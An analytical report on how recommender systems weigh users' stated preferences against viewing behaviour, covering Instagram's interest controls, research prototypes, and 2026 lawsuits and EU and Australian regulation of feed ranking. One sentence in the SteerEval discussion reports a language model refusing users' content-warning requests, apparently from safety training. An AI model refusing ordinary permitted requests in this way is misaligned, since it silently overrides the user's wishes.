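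*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) helps to show which behaviour is a poor guide to users' stated values. The correlation between a user's stated values and the posts the algorithm amplified was −0.15, compared with 0.30 for posts from accounts the user followed. Likes and reposts also fitted people's values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party, but replies did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). The figures for individual actions are rough because they come from only 149 people. Still, they suggest that a firm can get closer to what people say they want by choosing its behavioural data more carefully. Following an account, for instance, is close to asking for more of its posts.

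Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when somebody engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content one coin or none. They wanted to interview people who had a gap, so they left out the four who showed none. The study therefore can't show how common gaps are. The threshold is also generous, because an even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so a person who gave a post one coin was barely marking it down.

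The interviews are more informative than the coins. One participant had liked a conspiracy post once and then received many more. Participants also described an ideal feed for one of three fictional users, then arranged posts for that user. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did, and had trustworthy sources near the top. Unlike the stated-preference feed on Twitter, they contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking. This may be because people on Twitter said what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim's participants acted as designers, deciding what somebody else ought to see from a set of posts that the researchers had made politically mixed.

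### Reasons to distrust what people say

An owner who asks for more documentaries may be describing the person they would like to be. A poster on the two-selves model by Kleinberg and colleagues cites research on film rental that treats documentaries as what people feel they should watch and action films as what they want to watch. Asking for a documentary doesn't commit the owner to watching it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than statements, because what people say may not predict what they do, and because they may give the answer they think the questioner would like.

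People also use feedback strategically. Some report or block posts on social media to push them down for everybody else, so platforms cap how much these signals count. But people also click and skip strategically, which weakens the argument for ignoring what they say they want. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many deliberately clicked on posts to get more like them, or quickly skipped ones they disliked so that the app would register this. Some people even skip videos they enjoy because their feed has become repetitive, so a recommender that treats every skip as dislike will get their preferences wrong.

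Cen, Ilyas and Madry (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation*, explain why people might do this. In one of their examples, a viewer wants pure comedies in one mood and pure dramas in another, but the platform assumes that everyone has a single taste. When the viewer honestly watches both, the platform concludes that they like films that are half comedy and half drama, which they never want. The viewer does better in the long run by hiding one of the moods. If the platform instead lets people say which mood they are in and learns a separate taste for each, honest behaviour becomes the viewer's best strategy, and the platform stops recommending films for the wrong mood. The family's television has the same problem, with a parent and a child in place of the two moods. Asking on the screen who is watching would improve both the behavioural and the stated data.

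The hardest objection to ranking by stated preferences is that customers may cancel. Suppose a subscription service ranks uplifting documentaries above crime shows because its customers say they want that, and more of them cancel. The cancellations alone don't show whether the customers' statements were false or the customers are better off without the service.

The two-selves model helps a little here. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to use the service at all, so a cancellation is better evidence of considered preferences than another hour of viewing. If the documentaries had served the reflective self, fewer people should have left, which counts against the statements. But real cancellations have other causes. A customer may have watched the six documentaries they wanted and be content, or a teenager in the house may have complained. The firm can learn more by asking people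 why they are leaving and, some months later, whether they regret it. It will be tempted not to ask, because a subscription business loses money when a satisfied customer cancels.

### Which of them is what the owner wants

Behaviour is the weakest evidence of what the owner wants, although it supplies most of the data. Seven watched episodes can mean that the owner benefited a great deal or hardly at all, and on a shared television someone else may have watched them. Behaviour deserves more weight when it takes some thought, as when the owner searches for a series by name instead of letting the next episode start by itself.

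In principle, the owner's considered judgement, meaning what they would still want after thinking it over and seeing how their evenings turned out, has the best claim to count as what the owner wants. It corrects an impulsive click, and can also correct a New Year's resolution that the owner no longer endorses in March. Kim and colleagues, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, list three things a considered preference might refer to: what a person would desire if rational and informed, what is best for that person, and what is morally right. Only the first can count as what the owner wants. A firm that counts the other two will attribute its own views on health or morality to the owner, and will no longer be able to tell the owner's requests from its own duties.

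Nobody can observe an owner's considered judgement directly, and a firm that earns money from viewing time can always claim that the owner would, on reflection, want more true crime. So in practice the firm should act on what the owner has said. A request, like a click, is evidence of what the owner wants, but it is also an instruction from the person entitled to give one, and the owner can correct it when it turns out badly. The owner's viewing behaviour can fill in what the request leaves open, such as which documentaries to show, and can give the firm a reason to ask again.

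The firm could find out what the owner wants by asking one question on the family's television. After a month, it could tell the owner that they asked for less true crime but the household watched six hours of it anyway, and ask whether to keep or drop the request. If the owner drops it, the viewing record was the better guide to what they want. If the owner keeps it, the firm can no longer treat the 48 predicted minutes as evidence that the owner wants true crime.

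## Making the ranking obey a stated preference

Suppose the owner answers that the request for less true crime still stands. The simplest thing the firm can do is add the fit score from the five-programme example to the ranking score, multiplied by a weight *w*:

*score* = predicted minutes + *w* × fit

With *w* = 40, stunt videos score 92, the documentary 66, the sitcom 56, true crime 52 and news 28. The documentary moves up to second and true crime drops to fourth, which is roughly what the owner asked for.

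### Why one weight may change little

The improvement may not last. When a new true-crime series comes out and its predicted minutes double to 96, its score rises to 100 and it moves to the top of the screen, although neither the request nor the weight has changed. The firm would need a weight of more than 82.5 to keep the documentary above it that night. The predictions change with every evening's viewing, while the request is entered once and has a fixed effect, so a weight that seemed large enough when an engineer chose it can become too small.

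A weight can only raise programmes that candidate generation has retrieved. A household that has mostly watched crime programmes might get 500 candidates that include only three documentaries. A very high weight on documentaries would put those three at the top, but there would be no documentary left for fourth place. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), a method for steering recommenders with written requests, therefore lets the request influence which items the software retrieves as well as their final order.

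The firm may also be weighting the wrong prediction. Meta's software predicts how likely a person is to press "show less" on each post. A bigger penalty on that prediction would do little to enforce people's requests, because it would push wanted posts down about as much as the rest. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions for posts that matched what people had said they wanted with the predictions for posts that didn't. The 90th percentile was 0.208 for the matching posts and 0.199 for the others.

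### How Instagram carries out an edit

Meta has built a system that deals with all of these problems. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the software behind Your Algorithm, an Instagram screen that shows people the interests the app has inferred about them. According to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, people can remove topics, add new ones and name things they want to see less of, but they can't ask for fewer ads.

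A language model reads a selection of the person's recent activity and proposes interests in ordinary words, such as "painting". The software then searches the person's history for events that support each interest and drops any interest with fewer than three such events. When the list was compared with a reference list that another language model wrote, this filter raised the share of listed interests that were correct from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of reference interests that the list captured from 46.2% to 28.7%.

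When a person edits the list, the software stores the edit separately from the model's inferences and gives it precedence until they change it. An inferred interest can expire as the evidence for it gets old. If a person removes reality TV and then watches some, the model can't put it back on the list. An interest that the person adds needs no supporting events. This is sensible because people often ask for things they haven't been watching.

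Several separate mechanisms then act on the edit:

- **Dedicated sourcing** looks for videos on an added interest by four methods, including a word search and a search near related videos in the person's own history. Only videos that pass a test of topic join the ordinary candidates.
- **Ranking boosts** temporarily raise the scores of matching videos, because a new interest has little behaviour behind it and the usual predictions would rank it low.
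- **Reserved positions** hold a few places near the top for videos that match a recent addition. This is a constraint on the slate, so a matching video can get a place without winning it on score.
- **Suppression** filters out videos on interests that the person has removed.
- **An exposure controller** counts how many videos on each interest the person has seen lately. Boosting every match could fill the feed with painting, so the controller holds a topic back when its count is high and requests more when the count has faded.

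The ordinary viewing history also records what people do with the videos they receive. If someone who asked for painting videos enjoys them, the main recommender learns to suggest painting without a request, and the dedicated mechanisms are needed less.

### What Meta measured

All the figures come from Meta's account of its own system. When 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests, they judged about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without being personally interested, and 29% passing interests.

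On the day that people declared new interests, the average user received at least one matching video for 79.6% of them. This figure covers only users who went on to watch more than ten videos that day. A separate AI model, given a sample of the videos, judged 87.2% of the matches to be on topic.

To find out which mechanisms were responsible, Meta randomly assigned users to five groups and switched off one more mechanism in each successive group.

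| Mechanism, in order of removal | Fall in same-day delivery (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ranking boosts | 8.7 |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 |
| Filtering and suppression | No measurable change |
| Dedicated sourcing | 13.7 |
| All of them together | 33.5 |

Many new interests still got a matching video with everything switched off, because an ordinary feed sometimes contains one by chance. Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that this happened for roughly 46% of them, though the experiment defined success a little more narrowly. The split between mechanisms also depends on the order in which Meta removed them. Sourcing was removed last, when no boosts or reserved places were left to promote the videos it found. If Meta had removed it first, the other two mechanisms would have had fewer videos to promote, and sourcing's share might have been larger.

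Of these mechanisms, only the boosts change the ranking score, and they account for about a quarter of the total effect. The rest comes from choosing which videos could be ranked and from reserving places. So even if a firm published its full scoring formula, with a generous weight on stated preferences, outsiders couldn't tell whether the firm obeyed those preferences.

Suppression needed a separate experiment because it removes videos. The existing filter caught videos in the same cluster as a removed interest. Meta compared it with a version that also lowered the rank of similar videos among ordinary recommendations. The share of removed interests that reappeared the same day fell by 11.8%, and after 28 days it was 24.0% lower. These are relative changes, so if 50 of every 100 removed interests had been reappearing, the new version would cut that to about 44 on the first day. A person's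 removal therefore takes full precedence in the stored list, but much less in the videos they are shown.

The controller was easier to justify. In a six-day randomised comparison, Meta's measure of days when one topic flooded the feed was 15.4% lower with live counting than with an older version that updated its counts once a day.

Meta also found that users who had declared an interest liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched one and 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on each matching video and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip it within three seconds. This comparison is only descriptive, because nobody assigned videos to the two categories at random, and they may differ in length, subject and position in the feed. People may value what they ask for but watch it briefly, they may ask for things they only half want, or the sourcing software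 may find videos on the right subject that aren't very good. Whatever the explanation, a firm that judged the system by viewing time per video would conclude that following users' stated interests was a mistake.

### Requests written as sentences

Instagram's list works with topics. Carroll and colleagues wanted a recommender to handle requests such as "never show me war movies" or "movies with a green ogre", and they put the request into the ranking score as one more term:

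*score*(*u*, *i*, *r*) = *base score*(*u*, *i*) + *w* · *v*(*u*, *i*, *r*)

Here *r* is the request and *v* is an estimate of how satisfied person *u* would be with item *i*, given that request. A language model could make this estimate well, but it is too slow to do so for every item in a large catalogue each time somebody types a request. The researchers had a language model rate a sample of films against 220,000 simulated requests, then trained a much faster model to imitate its ratings. The faster model turns the request into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings it has already computed for the films. This is fast enough to search the whole catalogue, so the request can bring in films that the ordinary candidate stage would have missed.

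In a study of 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, people spent eight minutes with ordinary genre and decade filters and eight minutes with the filters plus written requests. They rated their satisfaction at 5.7 out of 7 with written requests and 4.9 without. They marked a similar share of films as interesting (16% with requests and 14% without), and they had already seen fewer of the recommended films (5% against 15%). The participants were film enthusiasts using the system on purpose, so the result may not apply to a tired household watching television. The researchers also set the control weight at 0.995. They describe the combination as an interpolation, so if the control weight and the weight on past ratings add up to 1, past ratings had almost no effect on the recommendations.

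Xu and colleagues blend a request with engagement in a similar way:

*final score* = *α* · *fit to request* + (1 − *α*) · *predicted engagement*

Before blending, however, their system adds candidates that suit the request and deletes any item whose fit falls below a threshold. On the family's television, deleting true crime would solve the problem of the new series, because a deleted programme can't return however high its predicted minutes rise. But the owner asked for *less* true crime, and deletion removes all of it. A filter works for a request never to see something, but showing less of it requires a mechanism that can count how often it appears, such as Instagram's exposure controller.

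Meta tested the system for several months on adults in the United States and Canada, who gave feedback through buttons that a language model had labelled to suit each post. Among users who got the new buttons with no change to the ranking, clicks on the controls rose by 3.30%, but the number of posts they disliked did not change significantly. With the full system, dislikes fell by 2.74%. Better feedback buttons are therefore of little use until the firm also changes how it uses the feedback. The overall effect is small, probably in part because most people never press the buttons.

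Requests for less of a topic are harder to satisfy than requests for more. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested 94 film topics, from genres to content warnings, with ten users' profiles for each. They added a sentence asking for more or less of the topic to a written profile of the user's tastes, then had the software rank 100 films, half of them on the topic. They measured how much the request changed the chance of an on-topic film ranking above an off-topic one. When a language model scored the films, requests for more worked on 89 topics and requests for less on 76. The average shifts were modest, at 4.8 and 2.7 percentage points respectively.

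When users asked for less of something, a faster ranker based on embeddings raised the chance of recommending it by 4.7 points. This is probably because a sentence about not wanting horror is still about horror, so adding it moves the profile closer to horror films. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), Higley, Burke and colleagues describe building a personalised newsletter of Associated Press articles. They deal with this problem by scoring interest and disinterest separately and subtracting disinterest from interest.

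Some requests also failed because the language model lacked information about the films. A request to avoid films in which the dog dies, for example, had almost no effect. When Zhou and colleagues told the model which films had the relevant feature, the average effect of requests for less of a feature grew from 2.7 points to 16.8. They used a small model without special training, so a current commercial system should do better, but it would still need accurate descriptions of its catalogue. They also excluded 53 content warnings because the model often misread the request or refused it, probably because of its safety training. When a model refuses in this way, the firm's rules override the user's request, possibly without the firm or the user noticing.

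### When later viewing contradicts the instruction

All these systems need a way to handle conflicts between what people request and what they watch, as when someone asks for less true crime on Monday and watches three hours of it on Thursday. In October 2026, Facebook began to accept requests in people's own words. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) promises that recommendations will respond within the same session and that the software will combine what people write with everything it has already inferred about what they enjoy. The announcement gives no rule for conflicts between the two and does not specify how long a request lasts. On Threads, another Meta app, a request made in a public post expires after three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Instagram's stored edits last until the person changes them.

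Researchers don't have a standard answer either. Higley and colleagues looked for published work on combining users' declared topics with their clicks and found little they could use. Few of the usual accuracy measures account for whether a system follows users' stated preferences, so the team mostly looked at the results and judged whether they seemed right.

Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, gives the example of somebody who reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed keeps returning to the illness. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated term unless the person deliberately changes it, and that reading one related article shouldn't end it. A softer request to "show less" can adapt to behaviour, provided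 that the firm makes this clear. Applied to the family's television, the proposal might work like this:

| The owner's instruction | When it ends | What later viewing may change |
|---|---|---|
| "No more true crime" | When the owner lifts it | Nothing |
| "No true crime this month" | At the end of the month | Nothing |
| "Less true crime" | When the owner changes it | How much less, within a limit the owner can see |
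| "More about the election this week" | At the end of the week | Which election programmes to show |

This seems right, mainly because someone who never watched true crime would have no need to ask for less of it. The owner asks because they expect to watch it when it appears, so a rule that lets later viewing cancel the request will cancel it in exactly the cases it was meant for. The European Commission has provisionally found a weakness of this kind in TikTok's "not interested" button, according to advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*. TikTok rejects the findings, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

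The best argument against following a stated preference is that people forget their settings. An owner who banned true crime after one upsetting series may have no objection to it two years later, and may never think to check the menu. But the firm can remind the owner and offer to lift the ban, which is better than guessing from what the household watched. The firm can also follow the instruction without blocking deliberate choices. Trattner points out that pausing recommended disaster videos needn't stop anybody from finding a newspaper's coverage through search. Similarly, an owner who searches for a crime series by name should get it, and the search shouldn't change the home screen.

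A firm could instead let the owner decide how much behaviour counts. For *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a mock-up of TikTok with separate sliders for five kinds of data, including declared interests and past interactions, and a setting for how far back the data should go. They showed it to 19 people, who generally welcomed the extra influence. The owner could use these sliders to turn past viewing down and declared interests up, and the conflict would rarely arise. But few people use the controls they already have, so most households would keep the firm's default balance.

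### Whether more control narrows the news

Stated preferences made a simulated Twitter feed more one-sided, so a recommender that obeys its users well might narrow their view of the news. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested this with 102 Americans in late 2021. All of them could vote articles up or down, and half also had sliders for each of 11 political topics, which set how much of the topic they saw and how liberal or conservative the articles were. The ranking score weighted a model trained on the person's votes at 0.4 and the match with their declared interests and politics at 0.6.

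Everybody voted on 30 articles, which took about an hour. The researchers then compared the 200 articles the system ranked highest for each person at the start and at the end. They scored extremeness from 0 (centrist) to 2 (most partisan), and variety from 0 (all articles had the same political leaning) to 1 (articles were evenly spread across five leanings).

People with sliders changed how extreme their recommendations were, but not all in the same direction. Among people whose recommendations were moderately or highly extreme at the start, the extremeness score fell by about 0.4 with sliders and hardly changed without them. Among those who started with the least extreme articles, it rose by 0.15 with sliders and fell by 0.12 without. Variety fell by almost the same amount with sliders (0.17) as without (0.16), though in the middle third of starting variety it fell less with sliders (0.12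 against 0.27).

More control therefore didn't narrow the news any further on average, but it didn't stop the narrowing that happened anyway. The evidence is thin because each third contained only about 34 people, split between the two groups, and none of the differences between the groups would pass the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple tests. An hour with a research tool may also be weak evidence about years with a real feed.

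People were poor judges of the variety they were getting. Those without sliders generally agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives, but many changed their minds after the researchers showed them a chart of the articles' leanings. The sliders also offered no way to ask for variety within a topic. A person who wanted to hear from both left and right on taxes could only drag the slider to the centre, and the software could respond with only centrist articles.

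## The duties the law puts on the firm

A firm could follow every request a device owner makes and still break the law. Different legal duties require a ranking to do different things.

| What the law demands | What the firm has to do | On the family's television |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a harm | Remove or change whatever foreseeably hurts people | Keep dangerous stunts from the child |
| Assess and reduce a risk | Study what the ranking does to people over time, and change it if necessary | Find out whether one bleak programme leads to fifty |
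| Offer a choice | Provide a setting and obey it | Let the owner turn off personalised rows |
| Give certain content a place | Show it prominently, whatever its score | Put public-service news among the first three items |

Most of the recent law concerns social media, so it applies to a television only in part or by analogy. It is still the best guide to what courts and regulators expect from a ranking objective.

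### A harm the firm should have foreseen

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently harmed a young woman, Kaley G.M. She was 20 at the time of the trial and had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to The Indian Express' *Social media addiction trial* (2026). She said she became addicted and that this led to anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body. To win, she had to prove the four elements of negligence in California law: a duty of care (a duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm), breach, causation and harm.

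In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jurors found YouTube negligent in its "design or operation" and found that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. They also found that YouTube knew, or should have known, that its design was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way, and that the company failed to give the warning a reasonable platform would have given.

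Meta blamed the plaintiff's personal circumstances and medical history. The law requires a platform to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, not the only cause, so that argument could succeed only if the platform's own part was minor. Evidence from inside the companies showed that they knew of risks to younger users. The words "should have known" also cover risks a firm didn't know about, so a firm that runs experiments on its ranking can't use ignorance as a defence if a reasonable firm would have looked for those risks.

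The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from Google, which owns YouTube. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), for totals of $4.2 million and $1.8 million. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* reports that Meta has appealed and YouTube plans to. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to one app. The sums are tiny for these companies, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

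### Is a ranking design or content?

Earlier lawsuits of this kind usually failed because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that protects internet platforms from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by suing over the product's design, especially autoplay and the endless feed. Judge Carolyn Kuhl told the jurors to decide whether the harm came from other people's content, in which case Section 230 would apply, or from the companies' own design choices.

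That distinction is easy to apply to autoplay, which works the same way whatever plays next, but much harder to apply to a ranking objective. The firm designs the objective, but any harm reaches people through the items it selects. A lawyer could challenge autoplay on the family's television without naming a programme, but could hardly challenge the ranking of stunt videos without referring to what the videos show.

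American courts haven't settled the question. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a dangerous challenge that, according to her mother's lawsuit, TikTok had recommended. A federal appeals court let the case continue because it found that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. Meta also tried to use Section 230 to stop a lawsuit by American states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026) reports that another appeals court dismissed Meta's appeal in August 2026 and let the trial go ahead.

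A firm can also be liable for what it tells people about its product. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties in a consumer protection case about whether it had misled the public on safety. Meta disagrees with that verdict too. The same reasoning could apply to a ranking control. If a television has a button labelled "show less true crime" and the firm knows that pressing it changes almost nothing, the label is arguably a false statement to the owner.

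### What Meta agreed to change

The states' trial began on 18 August 2026 and Meta settled eight days later. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Reports of the size of Meta's settlement vary. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a maximum of $17 billion over ten years. Meta (2026) puts it at about $18 billion, of which roughly $12.7 billion is committed. The other $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) attributes the difference to a separate settlement with Texas. This fits the two announcements, since only Meta's lists Texas among the participants.

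Most of the terms limit when and how long people under 18 can use Instagram and Facebook. By default, they get two hours a day across both apps and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. Meta will mute most notifications during school hours and hide the number of likes. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

Only a few terms affect what appears in the feed. Teenagers will be able to set a feed without personalised recommendations as their default, and parents will be able to require it. Meta must also keep its existing restrictions on what teenagers can see. Otherwise, it can rank the feed by its engagement score during the two permitted hours.

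In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, written for the Center for Digital Democracy, an American campaign group, Kopp (2026) welcomes the limits in Meta's settlement but argues that they leave alone the company's reason for holding young people's attention, which is to sell it to advertisers. She calculates that $17 billion over ten years is about ten days of profit a year. She also points out that many of the protections work only if Meta correctly identifies who is under 18, using its own systems and with a commercial interest in the answer. The problem is worse on a television shared by a parent and a child, because even an accurate age for the account holder doesn't show who is watching.

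The limits might still help even if the score stays the same. In the two-selves model, a time limit would stop people who have had enough but keep watching, though it would also cut short sessions that people were still glad to be having.

### A duty to study the risk

Negligence law usually applies after someone has been hurt, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to look for risks in advance. Under Article 34, they must assess the serious risks their services create for society, including risks to children and to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and must consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender.

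A platform can therefore break the law by failing to study a danger properly, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to it. This fits the view of Milano and colleagues that a risk alone can wrong somebody. The DSA applies to TikTok but probably not to the home screen of the family's television, because its platform rules cover services that publish material supplied by their users.

In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules on the largest platforms, published preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought the app's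 time-management tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). Further preliminary findings, about the protection of minors, followed in July.

### The finding on TikTok's For You feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding on how TikTok ranks videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more somebody interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission calls the result a rabbit hole and considers it harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials said this was the first time that EU regulators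 had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including the "what I eat in a day" genre. Officials accepted that one such video might be harmless but objected to hundreds or thousands in a row. A ranking system can easily miss this kind of harm. Moderation software that checks videos one at a time would pass all of them, and a score calculated separately for each video does not account for the total. The firm needs to count what a person has already seen, as Instagram's exposure controller does.

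TikTok has a tool for this, called dispersion, which is meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that could become a problem through repetition. The Commission thinks it doesn't reduce the repetition enough. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds little evidence either way in TikTok's own risk report. The report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. In it, TikTok rates the remaining risk as "Medium", partly based on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works. Isola argues that the proper measure is how often, and for how long, people still receive a series of videos that are harmful when repeated.

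The Commission's other complaint is that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a person's express choice to see less of something, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but it stops working after a while, and refreshing the whole feed helps only briefly. A fixed weight on the owner's request for less true crime has a similar weakness. An official quoted in Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”* insisted that the button must have a real effect and that the system must not return to its old recommendations.

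The Commission wants TikTok to "rely more on users' explicit preferences" and to "disable viewing time as an indicator", as quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm. In the usual scoring formula, the first two changes mean increasing the weight on stated preferences and setting the weight on predicted viewing time to zero. Here the firm's duty agrees with the owner's wishes, because following those wishes is one way to reduce the risk.

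TikTok denies the accusation, telling Reuters that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distort how the platform works, and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control". The denial does not make clear whether TikTok disputes the relative weights, the effect on users or both. TikTok can now inspect the evidence and reply, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok might avoid a fine by offering changes, as it did in an earlier part of the investigation, about advertising. That part ended with binding commitments in December 2025, according to ČT24, the Czech public broadcaster's news service.

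The evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh. Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. But they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, so nobody else can repeat the tests. One official said investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm. That is reasonable for the claim that the button's effect fades, because a tester can press it and watch what happens. The claim about weights is harder to establish this way, because the effect could also fade if the software stops counting old presses or applies each press to one video rather than to the topic.

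Martin also describes the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Bloomberg reported that an internal TikTok review found he had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure. Firms normally test changes this way, but when the change is a safeguard against serious harm, the firm already suspects that the control group is in danger. A short test with a small group is easier to reconcile with a duty of care than a long test with a tenth of users.

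### Obeying the owner does not complete the duty

The Commission's remedies would bring the ranking closer to what people ask for, but they wouldn't remove every risk. A person with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more videos about dieting, and a system that relied entirely on explicit preferences would keep recommending them.

Ranking by fit alone would leave the same gap on the family's television. The owner would get less true crime, but the stunt videos would stay near the top, where the child can still see them.

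Explicit preferences also don't help the many people who never state any. Disabling viewing time would reach these users, since it changes everybody's ranking. But likes are also engagement, and the Commission's account of the loop includes liking videos as well as watching them, so a feed that ranks by predicted likes could still narrow. Televisions get almost no likes, so disabling viewing time there would leave the firm with very little information about households that haven't stated any preferences.

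Officials described the TikTok case as a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The Act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The word "solely" makes this much weaker than the requirement the Commission wants to place on TikTok. A firm that gave viewing time a weight of 0.99 and declared interests a weight of 0.01 would no longer be relying solely on engagement, although the feed would hardly change. A rule about what the child sees would be harder to satisfy with a nominal change.

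### A right to refuse the ranking

Some laws let people avoid personalised ranking rather than correct it. Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to infer things such as a person's interests. An official quoted by Mediafax said that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose its non-personalised feed.

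Australia has now combined a right of this kind with a duty to prevent harm. Its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. Online services must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from content, people's conduct and platform features, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. A rule called "My Feed, My Way" lets people opt out of personalised recommendations in their default social media feeds. The maximum fine is A$109 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

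The law also requires yearly risk assessments, which must cover addictive features, and it lets people sue companies directly instead of relying on the regulator. The Australian Computer Society reports that the law will not come into force for about a year. A court hearing a lawsuit under it may well have to decide, as the Los Angeles jury did, how far a platform's design caused one person's harm. The opt-out is simpler to enforce, since a tester can turn personalisation off and see whether the feed stops responding to their behaviour.

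An opt-out is a crude way to honour a preference. A chronological feed ignores a person's viewing history, but it may also ignore a request for less true crime. People in the 2023 Twitter study slightly preferred the engagement ranking to the chronological one overall, so many would have to give up a ranking they like to avoid the parts they dislike. Opting out also leaves the default ranking unchanged for everyone else. With 0.2% of users opting out, a platform can fully comply with the duty to offer a choice while the other 99.8% still see the feed that worried the regulator.

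Default settings matter more than whether an alternative exists, so parents' power to require a non-personalised feed could have more effect than a teenager's right to choose one, though parents also have to act. In February, the Commission criticised TikTok's parental controls for taking extra time and skill to set up.

### Rearranging the television

The European Media Freedom Act gives television owners a more direct right. From 8 May 2027, Article 20 entitles users to easily change the configuration, including the default settings, of any device or interface that controls access to television, radio and similar media services, to suit their interests or preferences. Manufacturers, developers and importers must build in a way to do this freely and at any time.

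For the family, this should mean that the owner can move a favourite broadcaster's app to the front of the screen and keep it there. It is less clear whether the right extends to a row of programmes that the software reorders every evening. A court could treat the ranking objective as part of the "configuration", which would entitle the owner to change it. It could also decide that the article covers only lasting settings, such as which apps appear and in what order. The narrower reading seems more likely, because any changes the owner made to a recommended row would be lost at the next update unless the firm built a control over the ranking itself.

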